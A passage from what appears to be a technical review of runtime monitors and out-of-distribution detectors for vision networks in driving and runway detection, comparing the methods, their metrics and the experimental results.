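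The team also checked whether perception made more errors on unfamiliar images. They took networks trained on German street scenes to label every pixel as a category such as road, car or person, and applied them to images from India. Keeping only the quarter of the Indian images that the detector rated most familiar raised one network's mean accuracy from 62.8% to 65.2%. The detector's ratings are therefore somewhat related to errors, but 2.4 percentage points is a small gain for discarding three quarters of the images. With the threshold used in the table, the detector accepted almost none of the Indian images, although the network still labelled much of their content correctly.

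### Softmax confidence and energy

The scores that need the least computation come from the perception network's final output. A softmax detector rejects a prediction when the highest class probability is below a threshold. It needs no fitting beyond choosing that threshold, and it catches inputs for which the network splits probability between known classes. It misses inputs for which the network gives a wrong class high probability, such as the images of clothing that a digit classifier labeled as digits.

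Part of the trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between the raw class scores. Raw scores of 9 and 1 produce the same top probability, 0.9997, as raw scores of 3 and −5. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The energies in these two cases are about −9 and −3. Familiar images tend to produce high raw scores and therefore low energies, so a detector with a threshold of −5 would accept the first input and reject the second.

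The idea became a standard method because it worked well on small photographs, but results on road scenes can be much worse. In Keser and colleagues' comparison, an energy detector that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 97% of images with hazards on the road, which is no better than guessing. A detector based on how evenly the softmax probabilities were spread accepted 88%. These results came from a network that labels every pixel, and a small object affects few pixels, so they may not apply to a detector that scores each object separately.

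Confidence scores have a further problem in object detectors, which already discard boxes with low scores. SMIRK, for example, discards those below 0.448, so any unfamiliar object that reaches its monitor has a fairly high score.

### Ranges and boxes for neuron values

Another group of detectors checks the values inside the network directly. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues describe two versions, both for classifiers, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*.

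The simpler monitor records the value of each neuron for all training images of a class and computes its mean μ and standard deviation σ. At runtime, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks whether each neuron is within μ ± 2σ for that class. This range should contain about 95% of familiar values, so in a layer of 80 neurons, about four will be out of range even on a familiar image. If the neurons varied independently, only 1.7% of familiar images would have none out of range. The monitor therefore counts the neurons in range and raises an alarm only when there are too few.

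Box abstraction takes account of combinations of neuron values. Engineers sort the training images of each class into clusters with similar neuron values. For each cluster, they record the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges define a box with one dimension per neuron. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if the new values lie outside all the boxes of the predicted class. In the two-feature example, a range check from −2 to 2 would accept both image A and image B, but several small boxes along the diagonal would reject B. Boxes can still have corners that contain no training data, and a single unusual training image can make a box much larger.

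On old benchmarks of digits, clothes, small photographs and traffic signs, the voting method mostly matched or outperformed the boxes. It also worked better on later layers. On handwritten digits, it detected 45% of unfamiliar images using one of the middle layers and about 73% using the last. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledged that both methods sometimes missed too many unfamiliar images, or raised too many false alarms, for industrial use.

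Dario and colleagues adapted boxes to runway detection in 2026. They built the boxes from the values the network computes just before its output, using only its correct runway detections in the training images. On test images with strong artificial noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues attribute such weak results to the monitor's dependence on the same network that the noise disturbs.

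### Unfamiliar input or model error

Researchers usually call all these methods out-of-distribution detectors. Dario and colleagues object that a network's internal values and outputs depend on both the image and how the network processes it, so abnormal values could mean either that the image was unfamiliar or that the network processed a familiar one incorrectly. They use the term only for detectors that rely solely on the input, or on other data about how it was captured, and class the rest as detectors of model error.

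| Detector | What it uses | Class under this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, deep SVDD | The image | Unfamiliar input |
| Distance or density, with features from a separate network | The image | Unfamiliar input |
| Distance or density, with the perception network's own features | Internal values | Model error |
| Neuron ranges, box abstraction | Internal values | Model error |
| Softmax confidence, energy | Output | Model error |

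Detectors that use the same formula can belong to different classes. A Mahalanobis distance, for example, can belong to either class, depending on where the features come from. Adding saliency weights to an autoencoder also changes its class, because the weights come from the perception network.

Guérin and colleagues' advice to judge monitors by the errors they catch applies directly to detectors of model error. EASA's objective EXP-05, however, concerns inputs, so an applicant for certification who offers only a check on the model's internal values may have to explain why that check also shows that the inputs are within the ODD.

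*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* shows that the boundary is less tidy than the table suggests. In that paper, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor that receives only the image but predicts how well a particular road-sign classifier will perform. They degraded ordinary images with effects such as haze and blur, at several strengths and in combination. Haze, for example, mixes each pixel x with a fog colour C:

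x′ = (1 − ε) x + ε C,

where ε runs from 0 for a clear image to 1 for solid fog. They ran the classifier on each degraded set, recorded its accuracy and gave the set a safety level. Accuracy above 90% might mean normal operation, and accuracy below 20% an emergency stop. The monitor then learned to predict the level from the image.

This monitor uses the input, as Dario and colleagues require of an OOD detector, but it is meant to predict model error. Its advantage is that it ignores haze the classifier can handle. But it is trained only on the kinds of degradation that engineers thought to simulate, so it offers little protection against unfamiliar objects.

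*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* defines "out-of-model-scope" in a way that leads to another check on internal values. The monitor rejects a prediction if the features it relies on are absent. This is meant to catch an image that looks normal but yields a confident answer for which the network had no proper basis.

### Why object detection is harder

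One score per image is enough for a classifier that gives one answer per image. But a street scene can contain dozens of objects, any of which may be unlike the training data, and a single score can't identify which ones are.

Checks that depend on the predicted class are difficult to apply to object detection. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) explain why the neuron ranges do not transfer in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. An image with a car and a pedestrian would count towards the ranges for both classes. But the pedestrian may affect only a few neurons, and different ones depending on where the pedestrian stands, so the "pedestrian" ranges would consist mostly of values unrelated to pedestrians.

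They solved this by dropping the classes and computing one range per neuron from 500 street images. An image's score is the share of neurons whose values fall outside their ranges. They compared this score with those of 100 other street images, the calibration set. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 3 of the 100 do, the p-value is 0.03. A low p-value indicates an unusual image. Checking once per image is fast, but it cannot show which object is strange, and one odd object among many ordinary ones may hardly change the score.

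A monitor can instead score each detected box separately, as SMIRK and the runway monitor do. This identifies the suspicious object, but if the detector misses an object, there is no box to score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in the standard test for such monitors. One detector, trained on driving images, found nothing in 59% of the images in one set of supposedly unfamiliar scenes, so published monitor scores on that set describe only about 40% of the images.

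Some of those empty results may be right, because developers train a detector to ignore everything outside its list of classes. A car doesn't need to detect a cloud, but it does need to detect a camel on the road, and a detector without a camel class may treat both as background. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors located unknown objects more easily when the objects resembled known ones, but also mislabeled them as known ones more often. A detector trained on horses is likely to put a box around a zebra and label it a horse, which gives the monitor a detection to check.

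The standard test also wrongly assumes that the unfamiliar images contain no known objects, and it counts every detection in them as an error. Montoya and colleagues found people in these images, some of them unlabelled. The test would have lowered a monitor's score for accepting a correct detection of one of these people. The team removed such images by hand, but older scores still contain the error.

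*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses a second, more general detector. This detector, SAM3, is a foundation model that finds whatever object a text prompt names.

1. The ordinary detector draws its boxes and gives each a class, such as "cow".
2. The monitor prompts SAM3 once for each class that the detector reported.
3. It compares each of the detector's boxes with SAM3's boxes for the same class, using intersection-over-union.
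4. It accepts a box if SAM3 has a sufficiently confident box that overlaps it enough, and otherwise rejects it.

If the detector labels an elephant as a cow, SAM3 should find no cow there, and the monitor rejects the box. The method needs no training on the developer's data. It outperformed the previous best method of its kind on both familiar image sets in the test, one of which was of driving scenes.

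The test was easier than real driving in one respect, because familiar and unfamiliar objects never appeared in the same image. The method worked best when it required very little overlap between the boxes. On a road, such a loose requirement could lead the method to accept a false detection of a scarecrow because its box slightly overlaps that of a real pedestrian standing next to it.

The monitor also prompts SAM3 only for classes that the detector has detected. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in an image, the monitor doesn't prompt SAM3 for pedestrians. A developer could prompt for pedestrians in every image, but would then be running a second pedestrian detector and would have to decide which one to trust when the two disagree.

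SAM3-O2D2 also doesn't measure whether an object resembles the training data. It would accept a pedestrian in clothes that don't appear in that data, as long as SAM3 recognized a person. With this approach, SMIRK could have kept many of the correct detections that its autoencoder discarded. But the approach would not satisfy a contract that requires a supplier to reject input "that does not resemble the training data".

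### Tests over a sequence of images

A camera delivers many images per second, so a monitor can wait for several unusual ones before it raises an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos combine p-values for this purpose. They compute an autoencoder or SVDD score for each image and turn it into a p-value by comparison with 2,040 calibration images. They then combine N p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ (ε p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε p_N^(ε−1)) dε.

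M, called a martingale, grows large only if many of the p-values are small. The following values are for ten p-values.

| p-values | M | log M |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Nine at 0.5, one at 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| All 0.01 | 180 million | 19 |

The result changes little after one strange image but enormously after ten in a row. If a new image scores higher than every calibration image, its p-value is 0 and M becomes infinite, so an implementation needs a positive lower limit for p.

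For SVDD, the ten p-values come from the last ten images, and the monitor raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold such as 14. The autoencoder version instead generates ten slightly different reconstructions of the current image and computes a p-value from each. To include earlier images, it keeps a running total, a method called CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ).

Subtracting the constant δ for each image brings the total back towards zero while the images resemble the training data. With δ = 6 and an alarm threshold of 156, each image with a log M of 20 adds 14 to the total. A run of such images triggers the alarm at the twelfth, which takes 0.6 seconds at 20 images per second.

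In 200 simulated runs, the SVDD version with these settings gave no false alarms in the 108 runs with little rain and raised an alarm in all 92 with heavier rain. The alarm came on average 0.9 seconds after the rain passed the limit. A car at 90 km/h travels 22 metres in that time, though the rain increased gradually and was at first only just outside the familiar range.

These results are less conclusive than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for values that gave few false alarms and a short delay, apparently on the same runs used to produce the results. If each of the 108 runs lasted about seven seconds, like the one they describe in detail, the runs total only about 13 minutes of driving. A test on real recordings also went well, but it compared cloudy motorways with sunny residential streets, which differ in surroundings as well as weather.

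If the p-values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, M would average 1 and could exceed 1,000 in at most one window in a thousand. This guarantee does not hold for successive camera images, because they resemble each other and their p-values are therefore not independent. As Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge, M is then only a useful score, and engineers have to set its threshold from recorded drives.

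SafeML compares whole distributions instead. In the version that Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, proposed for classifiers, engineers store the distribution of each input feature for each class in the training data. At runtime, the monitor collects a batch of inputs, sorts them by the class that the network predicts, and measures how far their distributions have moved. One of the measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

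D = max |F_training(x) − F_runtime(x)|.

If 20% of the training images have a brightness below 0.3, and 65% of the latest batch do, D is at least 0.45. The monitor can then request more data or treat the network's outputs as unreliable.

The first experiments used simple artificial data and network traffic. *Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, applied the method to traffic signs and a driving simulator, and addressed how many images a batch needs. It used power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. A common rule for comparing two averages is to use 16/d² images in each sample, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires 64 images, or about six seconds at SMIRK's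 ten images per second. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires 400 images, or 40 seconds. The true numbers are higher because successive images are similar.

Sequence tests therefore suit lasting conditions, such as rain, dusk or a dirty lens, but are a poor defence against an object that appears two seconds before a collision. A vehicle that faces both dangers also needs a separate check on each image.

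### Computing cost and data

Cai and Koutsoukos timed their detectors on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The times are medians for the braking system, which received a new image every 50 milliseconds.

| Step | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Distance network itself | 3.9 ms |
| SVDD | 2.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 15.5 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 31.4 ms |
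| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 64.7 ms |
| Nearest neighbours on raw pixels | 2,098 ms |

The paper describes the autoencoder and SVDD methods as fast enough for real-time use, but with 20 reconstructions the autoencoder takes longer than the interval between images. Even with ten, it takes eight times as long as the network it monitors. The computer in a car or drone is usually slower than a desktop and must also run the perception network. Desktop timings can help rule out a method, but only timing it on the intended hardware can show that it is fast enough.

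The nearest-neighbour result is so poor because the method compares about 150,000 values from each image with those of 8,160 training images. Storing those training images takes about 1.2 gigabytes. Grounding DINO supplies only 768 features per image, which reduces storage to about 25 megabytes, and the search needs proportionally less computation. Keser and colleagues also tried comparing a new image only with the average of all training features, so that the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of training images. With one version of CLIP, this increased the share of road-hazard images wrongly accepted only slightly, from 24% to 27%.

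Detectors that use the perception network's own values add very little computation, because the network has already produced those values. The energy score takes one short sum, and box abstraction takes a series of comparisons. A Mahalanobis distance with 768 features needs a matrix of about 590,000 numbers, which is small compared with most networks. A foundation model adds the most computation, because it is a second large network that has to process every image. SAM3-O2D2 also repeats part of the computation for each class that the detector reports, so it does more work in busy scenes, when there may be the least time to spare.

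The methods also differ in the data they need. An autoencoder needs many images but no labels. A Mahalanobis detector needs more training images than features, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. In practice it needs many more for a stable estimate. The runway monitor needs labelled images to separate correct detections from wrong ones. All the methods need familiar images kept out of the fitting, because a detector usually gives its training images higher familiarity scores than new images from the same source.

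### Deliberately crafted inputs

Adversarial inputs, unlike fog, dirt or strange objects, are designed to deceive a network. An attacker can alter an image, or paint a pattern on a real object, so that the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too, and recommend specific protection against them.

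Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on 105 simulated drives with black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The lines caused a crash in 69 of the drives, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 105. But the lines were not designed to evade the detectors. An attacker who knows about the detectors can look for an input that misleads the network and still appears familiar to them, a case that Cai and Koutsoukos leave to future work. High detection rates for rain or unknown objects therefore do not show that a monitor can withstand attacks, and a manufacturer that considers attacks plausible has to analyse and test for them separately.

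## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring the monitor

Most detectors of unfamiliar input produce a score, and engineers must choose the threshold above which that score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more of the inputs the monitor should reject but causes more false alarms. If the scores of acceptable and unacceptable inputs overlap, no threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed detections.

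Suppose a monitor gives four familiar images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar ones 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Alarm above | Unfamiliar images caught | Familiar images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A threshold of 0.35 is better than 0.25 or 0.45, however misses and false alarms are weighted. The choice between 0.35 and 0.65 depends on whether two misses are worse than one false alarm, which can only be determined from the hazard analysis.

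### AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images rejected at every threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for scores that separate the two groups perfectly. In the example, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

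The AUROC summarizes performance across every threshold, including those that nobody would use. Many papers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, which is the share of familiar images the monitor rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, a value near 0.95 is uninformative, because a monitor that rejects images at random has to reject 95% of all images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

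Papers use FPR95 for two quantities. Henriksson and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positive class, which gives the definition above. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) treats familiar objects as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar objects that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Keser and colleagues' results with foundation models also use this second definition. A contract that specifies an FPR95 should state which definition it uses.

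### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

A camera that delivers 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 image in 10,000 is OOD, and that the monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In an hour it catches about 10 of the 11 OOD images and raises about 1,080 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

The same monitor would look excellent on a test set in which half the images are OOD, because 99% of its alarms would be justified. On the road, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be justified. A monitor set to accept 95% of familiar images, as in Keser and colleagues' tests, would raise about 5,400 false alarms an hour.

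These counts treat every image separately. The 11 OOD images might all show the same object within a third of a second, and the false alarms might come in bursts, for example whenever the car drives under a bridge. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove isolated false alarms but not the bursts.

### Choosing the threshold from recorded images

Developers can set the false-alarm rate in advance because they have plenty of familiar images. For a 1% rate, they score familiar images that they did not use to fit the monitor and set the threshold so that 1% of the scores lie above it. A very low rate requires many more images. If a monitor raises no alarm on 30,000 independent familiar images, developers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Successive camera images are not independent, so the recordings have to include many different drives or flights.

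Developers cannot set the detection rate in the same way, because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the monitor encounters. If a monitor catches 59 out of 59 independent examples of fog, developers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of similar fog. This test doesn't measure how well the monitor detects other unfamiliar inputs, such as camels.

A monitor can also have an acceptable overall false-alarm rate but a high rate for one group. Of the correct pedestrian detections that SMIRK's monitor discarded, 92% were of the construction worker. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* therefore reports the range of actual false-alarm rates across groups of detected boxes when the nominal rate is 5%. A safety engineer could measure the rate separately for children, wheelchair users and people in work clothes.

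### Risk and coverage

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a monitor separates two groups of inputs. A system designer also needs to know how reliable the ML component is on the inputs the monitor accepts. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and risk is the share of those on which the component is wrong.

Suppose a detector is wrong on 10 of 100 images, and its monitor rejects 20 images, including 6 of those 10. Coverage is 80%, and risk is 4/80, or 5%. Rejecting 20 images at random would remove two wrong ones on average, leaving the risk at 10%. Random rejection lowers coverage without lowering risk, so it is a useful minimum standard for any monitor.

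### Henriksson and colleagues' comparisons

Henriksson and colleagues used several of these measures in an early systematic comparison of monitors. They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested three monitors on each. The baseline monitor uses the highest softmax probability. ODIN slightly alters the image and then rescales the softmax scores, which affects familiar and unfamiliar images differently. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class, which becomes more likely as the network's outputs depart from those typical of the training images.

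There were three sets of 10,000 unfamiliar images: other photographs (from the Tiny ImageNet collection), house numbers and random noise. The table gives ODIN's AUROC in per cent, followed by its false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

| Network | Other photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.4 / 56% | 97.2 / 10% | 95.5 / 8% |
| VGG16 | 86.5 / 61% | 88.2 / 45% | 5.5 / 99.8% |
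| WRN-28 | 89.1 / 48% | 83.5 / 42% | 99.8 / 0.5% |
| WRN-40 | 87.8 / 63% | 89.4 / 34% | 83.5 / 27% |

With an AUROC near 88%, ODIN still had to reject about half of the familiar images or more to catch 95% of the other photographs. The test was partly unfair, because some kinds of object appear in both collections. AUROC and the false-alarm rate can also rank monitors differently. On house numbers, ODIN had a worse AUROC but a better false-alarm rate with WRN-28 than with VGG16. With VGG16, ODIN nearly always rated random noise as more familiar than real photographs.

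No monitor was best in every comparison. The softmax baseline had a higher AUROC than ODIN on house numbers for three of the four networks. OpenMax mostly did worse than the baseline, which Henriksson and colleagues attribute to OpenMax being designed for a single threshold.

They also saved each network every ten passes through the training images and tested the monitors on each version. On the other photographs, the AUROC rose with the network's accuracy. But versions whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points could differ in AUROC by up to 10 points on the other photographs and 20 on house numbers. A developer who retrains a detector therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the detector's accuracy has hardly changed.

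In their earlier study, Henriksson and colleagues examined overfitting more closely. An overfitted network has learned details of its training images that don't apply to new ones. Better training methods raised one network's accuracy from 89.8% to 94.6% and the baseline monitor's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87, but once the networks began to overfit, the monitors missed more unfamiliar images. The study defines its miss rate at a threshold that no vehicle could use, because it rejects 95% of familiar images. The trend is a reason to check for overfitting, but the rates don't predict how many unfamiliar images a monitor would miss at a usable threshold.

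### Results on driving images

A later study, *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024), used street scenes instead of small photographs. Its three networks label every pixel of an image and were all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes. The monitor uses the network's outputs to compute a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel and rejects the pixel if the distance is too large. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain, and risk is one minus the IoU of the predicted and true areas.

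The assumed requirement was at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. The table shows how many of the three networks met it, and the coverage at 15% risk for the network that performed best on unfamiliar collections.

| Test images | Networks that met the requirement | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, cities not used in training | 3 of 3 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation set (Karlsruhe) | 2 of 3 | 93.5% |
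| A2D2 (south-eastern Germany) | 0 of 3 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0 of 3 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0 of 3 | 0.07% |

On BDD100K, the best network's risk was about 43% without the monitor and about 29% when the monitor rejected half of the pixels. But to reach 15%, the monitor had to reject almost every pixel. For one network, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk, because the monitor removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

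Henriksson and colleagues scaled the thresholds separately for each test image, which they describe as infeasible in operation, so a fixed threshold would probably do worse than these figures. However, the datasets differ in camera position and labelling rules as well as location. A2D2, for example, labels cobblestones separately from ordinary road, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about labels.

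### Scoring a monitor on errors

When these studies compute AUROC and FPR95 on small photographs, they count an unfamiliar image as one the monitor should reject, even if the network classifies it correctly. Guérin and colleagues argue that this measures the wrong thing, because a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions. Researchers normally adopt a substitute goal when the real one is hard to measure, but they can easily measure wrong predictions by running the network on labelled images. The substitute used here, detecting unfamiliar images, also has no clear boundary, as Guérin and colleagues showed with brightened photographs.

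Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, and it still let errors through. They also compared six real monitors across the same 54 combinations of image sets and networks, and the rankings changed with the scoring. A box-abstraction monitor caught the largest share of errors, but its OOD scores did not reflect this, so a team that chose by OOD scores might have discarded it. They set aside the problem of choosing a threshold and gave the other five monitors whichever threshold best balanced precision and recall. A developer who has to choose the threshold in advance could see a different ranking.

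Scoring monitors on errors also suggests fitting them only to training images that the network classified correctly. When the team did this with a simple box monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

The best reply to this argument is that developers cannot sample errors from conditions they have not thought of. If a labelled test set has no images of a runway seen through volcanic ash, the score on that set does not reflect how the monitor would behave in ash. A measure of unfamiliarity needs only the training images, so it might respond to ash that nobody anticipated.

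*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. They trained a monitor to predict whether a detector had missed anyone in an image, using images labelled by whether it had. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with features from DINO, a foundation model. They set each monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs and kept that threshold for all other images. The table shows the share of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted.

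| Test images | No monitor | Nearest-neighbour OOD detector | Trained failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Handmade figures | 31.5% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Average of six unfamiliar types | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The OOD detector hardly helped on ordinary photographs, as Guérin and colleagues would expect. The failure predictor's lead shrank from 19 percentage points to an average of 1.4 on unfamiliar types of image, and the OOD detector did better on sketches and handmade figures. Cartoons and tattoos are unlike anything a car needs to handle, and the predictor kept a lead of about three points on bad weather. The table also omits coverage, and a monitor can raise these percentages by rejecting many difficult images.

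One weakness of this reply is that an unfamiliarity score helps with unforeseen conditions only if it rises when they occur, and developers can test this only on conditions they have foreseen. Some evidence links such scores to errors. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, found that detection quality in simulated street scenes generally fell as the images' features moved away from those of the training images. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors do not measure unfamiliarity properly. Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty treat uncertain inputs as out-of-distribution, and those based on its features treat inputs with distant features as out-of-distribution. The resulting errors remain even with larger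 models and more data.

Guérin and colleagues recommend including out-of-distribution images in tests that count errors, which partly addresses the reply. Developers can then report how many errors the monitor catches in ordinary conditions and, separately, in each unusual condition they can photograph or simulate.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the same runway detector and scored each on how well it caught the detector's errors. They trained the detector on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew any box that didn't match it.

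- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees.
- The OOD monitor computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and edge measures from the DLR flights and rejects an image if any value was rare in training.
- The model-error monitor applies box abstraction to the detector's internal values.

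The scores come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). As Dario and colleagues use them, safety gain is the share of all images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the detector gets right but the monitor rejects. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's original error rate.

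The last two columns of the table are calculated from Dario and colleagues' figures and do not appear in their paper. The share of images rejected is safety gain plus availability cost. The error rate among accepted images, which is the risk defined above, is residual hazard divided by the share accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
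|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model-error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 35% | 19.5% |
| ODD + model-error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 28% | 17.6% |
| OOD + model-error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 17.7% |

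The three monitors together cut residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, at an availability cost of 0.311. But much of this reduction comes from accepting fewer images. Rejecting 48% of the images at random would give the same residual hazard, at an availability cost of 0.383. The error rate among accepted images was still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% among all images.

The ODD and OOD monitors barely beat random rejection on this test set. The OOD monitor caught about 91 images that the model got wrong, and rejecting as many images at random as the monitor did would have caught about 85. The ODD monitor caught about 102, compared with about 92 for random rejection. The model-error monitor caught about 88, compared with 47 for random rejection. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the share of rejected images from 28% to 41% without lowering the error rate among accepted ones.

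Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their combined safety gains are nearly the sum of the individual gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that reject images at random would also catch more errors together than separately. Three independent random monitors with the same rejection rates would have a combined safety gain of about 0.086, close to the measured 0.097.

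The right measure depends on what the aircraft does with a rejected image. If it can safely ignore the image and every accepted error is equally dangerous, residual hazard is the right measure, and halving it is worthwhile. If the aircraft waits for an image that the monitor accepts, the error rate among accepted images matters more. In that case, a pilot who relied on this detector would be almost as likely to get a wrong position with all three monitors as without them.

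The OOD monitor's 19% rejection rate also shows that a threshold can reject more images than expected on new data. Dario and colleagues mention cutting off the rarest 1% of values for each measure. With such a cutoff, the four measures together should reject well under 10% of images that resemble the training set. But the test images show different runways, and some lie outside the ODD, while the team had removed out-of-ODD images from the training set. A developer who needs a particular false-alarm rate should therefore set the threshold using images of locations that are not in the training set.

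### Runway images with fog, blur and noise

The first test set consists of clean images, but the OOD monitor is meant mainly for abnormal ones. In a second experiment, the team added artificial brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise to the same images, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude did not change, so the ODD monitor could not detect the alterations. The table gives results for some of the 15 conditions, with rejection rates again calculated from the published scores.

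| Images | Detector wrong | OOD monitor rejects | Model-error monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 13% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 95% | 17% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 28% |
| Light noise | 32% | 99.8% | 15% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 13% |

In five of the 15 conditions, the OOD monitor rejected every image, so its residual hazard was zero, as it would be with the detector switched off. Rejecting everything is sensible under strong noise, when the detector is wrong four times out of five. Under light noise, the detector was still correct on about 68% of the images, but the monitor discarded almost all of them. Dario and colleagues consider such losses acceptable because these conditions are rare.

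Medium frosted-glass blur caused the opposite failure. It nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected no more of the blurred images than of the clean ones. The monitor caught 16% of the errors, while random rejection at the same rate would have caught 19%. The four image measures evidently respond to some kinds of degradation but not to others that harm the detector more, so a high detection rate averaged over many conditions would be misleading.

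Different monitors do better on clean and altered images, so the better choice depends on how often each kind of image occurs and how good the detector is. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that 1 image in 1,000 has strong noise. With this detector's 20% error rate on clean images, noise causes less than 1% of all errors, so a monitor that detects noise helps little. If a better detector were wrong on only 1 clean image in 10,000 but no better under noise, noise would cause about 89% of its errors. The OOD monitor would then catch most errors, and would reduce availability only slightly if it rarely rejected clean images. However, this monitor rejects 19% of them, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with current monitors is too low for safety-critical use.

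### From errors per image to accidents

A monitor that scores well on individual images may not perform as well in the whole vehicle. Guerin and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars and a monitored detector controlled emergency braking. The monitor raised an alarm when image contrast was too low or when detection boxes appeared implausibly from one image to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing patches.

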